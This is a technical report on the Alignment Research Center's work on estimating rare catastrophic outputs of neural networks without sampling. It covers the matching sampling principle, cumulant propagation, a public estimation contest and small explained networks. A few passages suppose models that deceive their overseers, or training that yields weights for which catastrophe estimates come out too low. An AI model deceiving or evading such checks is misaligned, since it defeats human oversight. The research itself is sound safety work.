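Researchers have since used importance sampling on larger models for a related problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's randomly sampled responses to a fixed prompt will be harmful. Their distribution q comes from a version of the model they altered to make harmful responses more likely. They weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it.

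Researchers tested five models with publicly available weights, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. Ordinary sampling would have about a 5% chance of producing even one event that rare in 500 responses.

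These models are far larger than Wu and Hilton's, but the probabilities are also far larger than the 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ in the original benchmark. The method still relies on sampling harmful responses, and it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. They use extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues do, to predict the risk from prompts they haven't tested.

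No published study appears to have tried activation extrapolation on a language model with more than four layers. Parulekar and Liu write that larger models, realistic prompts and outputs longer than one token remain untested.

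## What standard should a sampling-free estimator meet?

After the experiments on language models, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to simpler networks and looked for a clearer way to judge its methods. Neyman writes in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. In 2025, ARC reorganized its research around the goal of estimating a network's average output without relying on sampling, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle.

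### The first version

The principle concerns a network M_θ, where M is the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and θ is the list of weights. M_θ includes the catastrophe detector, so the network's output is the number we want to average. The input x is a string of n bits, each set by a fair coin flip. To cover realistic inputs, we can treat a program that generates them from random bits as the first part of the network.

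The estimator G receives the weights θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, which sets how accurate the estimate has to be. In the first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every ε:

- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times;
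- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- G is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The limits on time and error come from sampling. Averaging N runs gives a mean squared error equal to the variance divided by N, and here N = 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs take. For a network that outputs 1 half the time, the variance is 0.25, so G's root-mean-square error can be at most half a percentage point.

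ARC limits the length of π because it hopes to learn π alongside the weights, which would be too slow if π were much larger than θ. Neyman also argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain far more structure than its size.

### What "mechanistic" means

Whether an estimate is mechanistic depends on how the estimator treats inputs it hasn't checked, not on how accurate the estimate is. For example, if a model has to choose between ten numbers, we might guess before analyzing it that it is right 10% of the time. ARC's *AlgZoo* counts this guess as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

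Suppose π contains only a simple argument that the network's average output is 0. G runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to Neyman, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs reveal the outputs for only a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and there is no structural reason to change the estimate for the others. If n is 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

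Christiano and colleagues' deductive estimator treats unchecked cases the same way. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects that this has a short explanation, and G could return 1 given that explanation.

Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* extends the rule to every part of a network. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't assume they are correlated in general. This rules out the activation extrapolation that Wu and Hilton tested on language models. The rule is meant for deceptive models. Winer points out that a single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone, and that deception would lie in how neurons work together, so examining them one at a time wouldn't help. He wants to break the network into pieces that are simple and independent, so that they can't combine to cause harm.

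A mechanistic estimator can still learn from individual results. In Winer's example, the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so the average shows which is more common. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so it scores −1.

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start from the assumptions that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated. Its initial estimate is 0, and each result changes only that number's own contribution to the average. It therefore divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the true average, because mathematicians have proved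 that the two scores balance out in the long run.

Winer acknowledges that the same method could do very badly if the scores didn't balance. In line with the no-coincidence principle, ARC expects that some argument would explain the failure and that adding it to π would correct the estimate.

The estimator could choose the 1,000 numbers at random and still be mechanistic. Neyman suggests, as a rough test, that a method is mechanistic if it uses no random or pseudorandom sampling, but says this test isn't entirely correct. According to Winer, an estimator can use randomness to decide what to check, as long as it doesn't assume that whatever it didn't check looks similar.

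Winer makes an exception for data about the world. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so an estimator has to learn this from examples. He thinks this is safe because training has shaped the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has shaped data about the world that way unless someone has tampered with it.

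ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of informal notes whose author warns that they contain major errors, explains the word as "feels pretty different from sampling". Ordinary sampling already achieves the required accuracy on average, so the principle is a substantial claim only because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic. Nobody can prove or refute that claim until someone defines the word.

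Neyman replies that ARC's opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. This is reasonable when ARC is testing a particular algorithm such as cumulant propagation, which clearly differs from sampling. The summary of Hilton's talk suggests that the principle could also formally define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Neyman's reply is less satisfactory for that use, because the definition would depend on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has defined.

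### Why only match sampling?

Neyman uses an imagined logic circuit with 100 input bits to explain why a mechanistic estimator should be able to keep up with sampling. A simple argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would be enough to notice the difference.

The difference might arise because several gates share inputs. In that case π can list the resulting correlations, and G doesn't have to run the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible settings by luck. Luck has no structure for π to describe, so π includes only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. G then runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings. If it doesn't have time for all of them, it checks as many as it can and assumes that half of the rest give 1.

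If the 1,024 outputs are like coin flips, the typical errors in percentage points are:

| Runs allowed | Sampling | Mechanistic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

At 512 runs, knowing which bits matter reduces the error by only half. Neyman expects many problems to have a range like this, where most of the remaining uncertainty has no structure and the estimator can only work through the cases. He therefore asks G only to match sampling in general. But trained networks have a lot of structure, and ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained ones.

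For rare catastrophes, the estimator has to be more accurate than sampling to be useful. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹² and G has time for 10,000 runs. The principle then allows a typical error of about 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times the probability, so G could return zero and still meet the standard. For random networks, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports some fairly accurate estimates of probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could measure with similar computation.

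In the online discussion of *Competing with sampling*, a commenter pointed out that ARC was comparing its methods only with the simplest kind of sampling. Other kinds, such as importance sampling, can be much more accurate. ARC replied that its principle almost implies that mechanistic estimators can match these methods too. Any such method is a program that takes random bits and returns an estimate, so we can treat the program as a network with those bits as its input. If ε is 1, the principle requires a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as one run of this program and takes about as long. ARC says "almost" because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, so it doesn't guarantee that a single one would work at every level of accuracy.

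The commenter still thought that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not a method also samples. That is a fair point about accuracy in general, but avoiding sampling matters most in cases like the SHA-256 model, where searching is hopeless.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) states the bolder conjecture that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method.

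### When the explanation contains the answer

The first version of the principle has a loophole. π could contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. This would satisfy the limits on length, time and error without explaining anything about the network.

Neyman closes the loophole by requiring G to answer many questions about the same network. The final version divides the input into a fixed part c and a random part x. For a language model, c could be the start of a conversation, and x could be the random bits that determine how it continues. The explanation π has to be ready before anyone chooses c. G then receives c and estimates the average output over x. Its accuracy requirement is

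E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over random choices of c, and E_x and Var_x are the mean and variance over x. The limits on time and on the length of π stay the same, and G must still be mechanistic.

If c has 100 bits, it has about 10³⁰ possible values, and π is too short to list an answer for each. A table of 1,024 answers might fit if c had only ten bits, but the principle has to hold for every architecture, including those where c is long.

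The final version also covers random networks. If we leave θ empty and let c be a complete set of random weights, there is nothing for π to explain, and G has to be accurate on average over random networks. ARC has made the most progress on this case, using cumulant propagation.

At the other extreme, the architecture could be a general-purpose computer that runs whatever program θ contains and stops it after a million steps. Neyman shows that an estimator for this architecture would solve the problem for every other architecture, because we can rewrite any network as a program only slightly longer than its weights. We can also combine the two cases by letting c be a random program and giving G no explanation. G's estimates would then have to approach the right answer for every program as G got more time, so G would have to find each program's structure by itself. Neyman calls this claim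 "arguably bold".

### Explaining a network during training

Knowing that a good explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so Neyman gives another version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits s, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training examples, and returns the trained weights θ. An explaining algorithm E takes the same random bits and returns π.

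For every T, there must be an E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. The accuracy requirement is the same as before, except that it also averages over s. Because E has the same random bits as T, it can follow every step of training and add to π as the network develops. If E takes as long as T, it doubles the computation needed for training, which Neyman considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. If neither algorithm has a time limit, T can find the worst possible weights and E can find the most helpful explanation, which gives the previous version of the principle.

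Winer uses an idea from cryptography to explain why E should follow training instead of analyzing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless, but someone who had watched training could still have recorded the structure as it formed.

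Christiano thinks it is very likely that good explanations exist. But in *Returning to ARC* he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

### Explanations that nobody can check

The matching sampling principle doesn't require G to check that π is true. Neyman defends this with an example in which T tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this, but it has no short proof to put in π. π can only state that the average is unusually high, and G has to use that statement without checking it.

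This seems to conflict with the idea that π should describe only structure. Neyman answers that π shouldn't include facts that are true by accident, but it can include unusual facts that result from how training selected the weights. He also argues that a solution to the train-and-explain version would be guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness in training, so nobody would need to check each explanation.

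That guarantee would apply only to explanations produced by the right algorithm E, so it would not hold if E had a bug or if someone replaced π with a misleading explanation. Neyman considers a version in which G must be able to check π, but this would multiply the time G needs by the size of θ. For a network with a billion weights, G would need about a billion times as much computation, which he doesn't expect to be feasible.

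### Accuracy on average

An estimator can meet the standard and still be completely wrong for some values of c. Suppose the network outputs 1 on 1% of random inputs for nearly every c, and G estimates this exactly. But for one c in two million, the network always outputs 1 and G returns 0. If ε is 0.01, G still satisfies the accuracy requirement, because such large errors are too rare to affect the average much. Sampling would not make this mistake, since the network would output 1 on a single run with that c.

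Neyman thinks requiring accuracy for every c would be too demanding. For example, c might be a program that the network runs on x. Since π can't depend on c, G would have to estimate the average output of even the hardest program without any explanation of how it works.

But ARC wants engineers to train models to lower G's estimate of catastrophe, and this training could favor weights for which the estimate is too low. The train-and-explain version covers every training algorithm, but it guarantees accuracy only on average over random seeds, so the estimate for a particular model could still be wrong. Winer says ARC's plan requires an "adversarially robust" estimator, which is a stronger property than the matching sampling principle guarantees.

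## Does the method beat sampling on random networks?

Cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks with few layers but loses on deep ones. Wu and colleagues showed this in May 2026 with two theorems and experiments. A public contest then tested both kinds of method on deeper networks. In the matching sampling principle, random networks are the case that needs no explanation π.

### What the theorems guarantee

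Both theorems concern MLPs of width n whose weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n. The inputs are standard Gaussians, and the number of hidden layers stays fixed while n grows. The estimator must have a mean squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for this. Each run takes about n² operations per layer, because each layer has n² weights, so the total time grows like n²/ε². By Theorem 5.1, the basic version of cumulant propagation also takes at most a constant multiple of n²/ε². By Theorem 5.2, if ε² is no larger than about 1/n², the factorized version takes at most a constant multiple of n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network.

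These running times follow from how the algorithm chooses K, the highest order of cumulant it tracks. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. The algorithm picks the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Stopping at order K − 1 would leave the squared error above ε², so nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε². Multiplying both sides by n² shows that nᴷ⁺¹ is less than n²/ε². When K is 3 or more, factorization reduces the work to about nᴷ operations, which is less than n/ε² by the same argument.

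For example, suppose n is 1,000 and the target squared error is one millionth. Ignoring constant factors, sampling takes a million runs, each using a million operations per layer, or 10¹² operations per layer altogether. Covariance propagation (K = 2) takes about 10⁹.

The constant factors depend on the number of layers, so the theorems guarantee that the method beats sampling only when the network is wide enough for its depth. The proofs also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect further work to extend the proofs to general activation functions, and they used ReLU in most of their experiments. They don't know whether a sampling-free method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error shrinks toward zero.

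They conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. In their experiments at width 256, the error grew roughly as Lᴷ in the deeper networks. Sampling's error, measured the same way, doesn't depend on depth.

If the conjecture is right, using higher-order cumulants compares less well with sampling in deeper networks. Increasing K by one multiplies the computation by about n but divides the error by only about n/L. Sampling with n times as many runs would divide its error by n. Each increase in K therefore makes the method's error about L times larger relative to that of sampling with the same computation.

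### Measurements at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights. To estimate the true values accurately, they ran the networks on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. They compared the algorithms' squared errors with those of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling, which would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match them. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage fell to between 10 and 100 times. With 8, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. At that size, the largest terms in the factorized version's operation count add up to about 7.5 trillion, roughly as many operations as 7 million runs of the network. To beat sampling, the method's squared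 error would have to be less than a seven-millionth of the output's variance.

The method also did badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse. This fits the conjecture, since raising L/n to a higher power helps little when L/n is close to 1.

The researchers also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than random draws do. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did on the shallower networks. Results for the GELU and tanh activation functions were similar to those for ReLU.

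Another experiment confirmed that the algorithm needs power cumulants and the extra full trace. Without them, it could no longer compete with sampling.

The advantage is generally smaller in running time than in operation counts, though the algorithms still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers. The operation counts are for an efficient program that never computes the same cumulant twice, whereas the researchers' program stores and processes many duplicates. It also spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which are slow in plain Python. The researchers expect better programming to close most of the gap.

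### Rare events

To test low probability estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold function, so the average output equals the probability that a neuron's sum is greater than 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold as the last. The researchers used the factorized algorithm with K = 3, which took about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

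With 5,695 runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. At that probability, sampling with 5,695 runs has a typical error ten times the probability, and it would need about 6 million runs to get within 30%. Cumulant propagation therefore takes about a thousand times less computation than sampling, a much larger advantage than it has for ordinary averages on networks of this depth.

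The researchers also tried two ways of extrapolating from samples:

- **Gaussian extrapolation** works like Wu and Hilton's GLD method, fitting a Gaussian to sampled values of the neuron's sum.
- **Cumulant extrapolation** also estimates the third cumulant from samples and uses it to correct the Gaussian.

Gaussian extrapolation did better than guessing zero, cumulant extrapolation did better still, and full cumulant propagation did best. Most of the error in Gaussian extrapolation came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Cumulant extrapolation also used the third cumulant, so its larger error compared with full propagation shows that propagation gave more accurate cumulants than sampling did.

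Cumulant propagation beat the alternatives for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation can therefore estimate the probabilities of some events that sampling would almost certainly miss, but with K = 3 it can't estimate probabilities like 10⁻¹⁸. These events are also just unusually large values of one neuron's sum in a random network, and that sum is close to Gaussian. Nothing in the weights makes the events happen only under special conditions.

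### Training on the estimate

Cumulant propagation's estimate is a smooth function of the weights, so a program can calculate how changing each weight would change the estimate. Wu and colleagues used this for distillation, which means training a student network to imitate a teacher network.

The teacher was a random network of width 16, and the student had width 8. Both had four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs on the same Gaussian input. To estimate it, the researchers treated the two networks as a single larger one that receives two copies of the input. They used covariance propagation to find the means, variances and covariances of the outputs A and B, which give the loss through the formula

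E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Training on the estimate worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about the same computation per step. Each method adjusted the weights 256 times.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the student stops being a random network as it learns, and the method has good guarantees only for random networks. The second is that cumulant propagation has no random noise, but any systematic error can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step. The noise in a random batch's loss estimate differs at every step, so it tends to cancel out.

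The experiment shows that this kind of training is possible on tiny networks. It doesn't test whether training can reduce the probability of a rare catastrophe, because the student's loss depends on common inputs, which appear in every batch of ordinary training.

### Averages of random products

ARC also reports fairly general sampling-free methods that compete with sampling at estimating the average of a product of random quantities. For example, the probability that several conditions all hold is the average product of variables that each equal 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

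For example, suppose two neurons' input sums are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.6. Each sum is negative half the time, so assuming independence gives a probability of 0.25 that both are negative. The first correction for the correlation, from the same series that covariance propagation uses, adds 0.6/(2π), or about 0.095. This raises the estimate to 0.345, compared with the exact answer of 0.352.

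Logical formulas often have the same form, since a list of requirements is satisfied only if every requirement is. Permanents also have this form, because a sum of products equals the average product times the number of products. Wu and colleagues list permanents and logic circuits among the problems researchers could use to test whether sampling-free methods can always match sampling.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

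In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, launched a contest to find better algorithms for random ReLU networks. Contestants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the final layer. They can use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

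The networks changed with each round, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describe:

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 68 billion |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 272 billion |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 trillion |

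In every round, the computing budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it uses, so lower scores are better. The fraction has a minimum, which contestants later reported as 0.1, so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute. Prizes depend on a final ranking rather than the public leaderboard. According to AIcrowd, that ranking comes from running each team's chosen program on new networks.

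ARC awards a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC favors sampling-free methods and is less interested in heavy sampling or finely tuned constants.

### Phase 1: sampling wins on deep networks

According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". This assessment by the organizers goes against ARC's expectation, at least for networks this deep. It doesn't refute that expectation, because ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, and contestants had only about six weeks.

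The strongest published entries ran the network on carefully arranged inputs instead of random ones. These networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output. Contestants could therefore average over the input's length exactly and choose only its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) takes its directions from a Kerdock set, a popular choice. The complete set has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different groups are about 86 degrees apart. Including the opposite of each direction gives 66,048 evenly spread inputs. The entry scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than ordinary sampling at 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

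Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, reported an even better score of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. The team combined arranged inputs with a sampling-free calculation for the first several layers, and used the difference between the two to correct the final average. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey of contestants' reports, says this correction reduced the error by about 18%. Other entries used estimated means and variances to find neurons that were almost always off or almost always on, and treated them more simply to save computation. *Phase I Submission*, which describes one such program, warns that the program doesn't transfer easily to other network designs.

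These programs use the network's structure, but they still count as sampling in ARC's sense because their estimates rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Sampling-free entries did much worse. Team Puffi also submitted one based on cumulant propagation. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* gives its score as about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, some 18 times worse than the team's other entry. It still improved on the original algorithm by replacing the fourth-order cumulants with a compressed summary. jamesrahenry reports that this cut the error by 77% compared with the K = 3 algorithm in the team's own tests. Another contestant abandoned a covariance-based estimator for a sampler that scored 23 times better, according to *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement*.

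The ratio of layers to width, L/n, helps explain these results. When L/n is 1/8, Wu and colleagues' conjecture implies that each additional order of cumulants reduces the error only about eightfold but multiplies the computation by about 256.

Further progress with arranged inputs may be difficult. According to jamesrahenry, a contestant called kaileh57 proved a limit using the standard approximation for infinitely wide networks. Under that limit, no other fixed set of at most 66,048 directions, with any nonnegative weights, could improve on the complete Kerdock set by more than about 0.02% on the proof's measure of error. The limit doesn't apply to programs that choose their inputs after examining the network's weights.

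The published entries might not represent the best ones. jamesrahenry reports that two top entries were more accurate than any published technique could explain, and that both disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescoring.

### Phase 2: cumulants recover on wider networks

The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower, which AIcrowd says was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 therefore tests whether width and depth matter in the way the theory predicts, but it is not a neutral test of which approach is better in general. L/n fell by a factor of eight, so for K = 3 the conjectured limit on the error fell by a factor of 8³ = 512.

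The most detailed account of a sampling-free entry so far comes from 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, whose program was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The factorized K = 3 algorithm would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation. 504aldo reduced the cost by reorganizing the calculation and by compressing the non-Gaussian effects that earlier layers had created. The program also approximates part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with one fitted number per layer. These were its main gains in accuracy:

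| What the estimate takes into account | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third-order cumulants as well | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Approximate fourth-order cumulants as well | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Adding third-order cumulants reduced the error about 90-fold. This is close to the factor of 64 that the conjecture suggests for this shape, though its constants could easily change that factor. After further savings in computation, the program's score was 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. 504aldo estimates that ordinary sampling would score about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. In Phase 1, the arranged inputs and other improvements made sampling about seven times better. With a similar gain here, sampling would still score about 30 times worse than the program.

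These are a contestant's own figures, but the program is public and other contestants have run it. 504aldo discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generated all of the program's code. ARC had encouraged this, partly to find out how much language models could contribute to its research.

Combining the two approaches has helped less. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged estimates from covariance propagation and a small amount of sampling, and scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. 504aldo calculated that sampling could improve the later program only if sampling's variance were at least 33 times smaller, but the best achievable reduction was a factor of 1.5.

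The leading entry on 10 September had about half of 504aldo's score, and its author had not published the method. 504aldo suspected that the leaders were tracking more information about fourth-order cumulants, but said they did not know. AIcrowd set 17 October 2026 as the deadline for Phase 2 entries, and a participant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November. There seem to be no official final results for either phase, so it is unclear whether the Phase 2 winners used sampling.

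## Can the method be extended to trained networks?

Nobody has yet extended the method to ordinary trained networks. ARC has part of a solution for one simple kind of trained network, and its researchers have more or less explained two others, with 10 and 32 weights. The rest of ARC's plan depends on extending the method, because a network with random weights can't do anything useful or dangerous.

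### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation leaves out a very large number of small terms. In a random network, these are about as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. For example, if the algorithm omits 10,000 terms, each either +0.001 or −0.001, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 when the signs are random, but 10 when the signs are all the same. Training can align the signs because it shifts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and thousands of weak effects that all push the output the same way can lower it a lot.

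Wu and colleagues proved limits only on the method's average error over random weights, so the error can still be huge for a tiny fraction of networks. Random draws almost never produce one of these networks, but training could, because it doesn't draw weights at random.

Training can also make one complicated relationship important. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made the third equal to the product of the other two. Any two of them are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But all three are +1 with probability 1/4, whereas presuming independence gives 1/8. The third-order cumulant captures this relationship. If it involved twenty activations instead of three, only a cumulant of order 20 would capture it, and a layer of width 256 has about 10⁴⁸ of those.

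In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC suggests giving the estimator an explanation π that lists the high-order relationships to track. An algorithm would update π after every training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step, and expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

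### Training only the second layer

The most developed attempt by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concerns a network with two layers of weights and a very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the second layer's weights, v, which combine the hidden neurons into a single output. In *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025), Neyman writes that he doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for this network, because for the worst choices of v, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

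ARC's alternative starts with f(x), the sum that the output neuron computes before it applies its activation function. If we knew the mean, variance and higher cumulants of f, we could find the network's average output. A polynomial in the inputs can approximate f closely, and once we write that polynomial in terms of Hermite polynomials, we can use a formula to compute its cumulants.

For example, suppose f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. To find the cumulant of order k, we count the ways to choose k terms of f in order, allowing repeats, and pair up their factors. Each factor must pair with the same variable in a different chosen term, and the pairs must link all the chosen terms. For the variance, each of the three terms can pair only with another copy of itself, so the variance is 3. For the third cumulant, we must choose x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, with x₁x₂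 linking the other two. We can choose these terms in six orders, so the third cumulant is 6.

To use this formula, the estimator needs the coefficients of f. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d fill a table with n₀ᵈ entries, and ARC puts these tables in π. They fit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of runs allowed for sampling. ARC believes it can build the tables alongside training. This is plausible because each coefficient is a sum of contributions from the hidden neurons, weighted by v, so an algorithm can update the tables whenever a training step changes v.

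The missing step was adding up all the pairings, an infinite sum for a realistic f. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. ARC needed a faster method for hidden layers that are large but not enormous. A group of linked tables contributes much only if every table in it is large in a certain sense, so one idea was to drop a group as soon as the calculation reached a small table.

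ARC's website listed no later post on this problem as of 28 September 2026. Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case. Neyman lists possible extensions, including deeper networks, hidden layers about as large as the input, training both layers, and other input distributions. He didn't know whether the finished algorithm would beat sampling in practice. The algorithm would probably be complicated, which could make it slow, but one that matches sampling on the worst networks might beat sampling on typical ones.

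### Explaining very small networks

ARC has also tried to explain small trained networks completely. In January 2026, it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that it trained on four families of simple tasks. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step to combine the new item with its own activations from the previous step.

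The task that ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts an analysis as an explanation only if it produces a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. It describes its results for three recurrent networks:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
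| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC analyzed the smallest network, which has two hidden neurons, and arrived at an idealized version that never makes a mistake. Suppose the list is 3, 5. After reading the 3, the neurons' activations are 3 and 0. After reading the 5, their sums are −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 and 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 2 and 0. In general, the final activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. The active neuron shows which number is larger, and the other number is the second-largest.

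The trained network does almost the same thing. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where the values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four of the regions, the answer is always right. In the other two, it would always be right only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,000. The network makes mistakes only when x₀ and x₁ are very close, so it is wrong on about one in 13,000 lists. ARC calculated this error rate with a handful of operations, while estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

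ARC also checks whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. It adds up how unlikely each fact in the explanation would have been by chance, measured in bits. A fact with one chance in two counts as one bit, and one with one chance in four counts as two. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons between a₀ and a₁ in four regions for 4, and their near-equality in the other two regions for 22, which makes 40 in total. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks 40 bits is plausibly about right here, though it didn't measure the selection.

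Checking every region separately is infeasible for large networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. One neuron roughly stores the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent one, and another records how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Others calculate what the maximum would be without some earlier number. This is useful because the smallest of these "leave-one-out" maxima is the second-largest number in the list. For the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest of these, 7, is the second-largest number. ARC used the same idea to design by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons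 that is 99% accurate.

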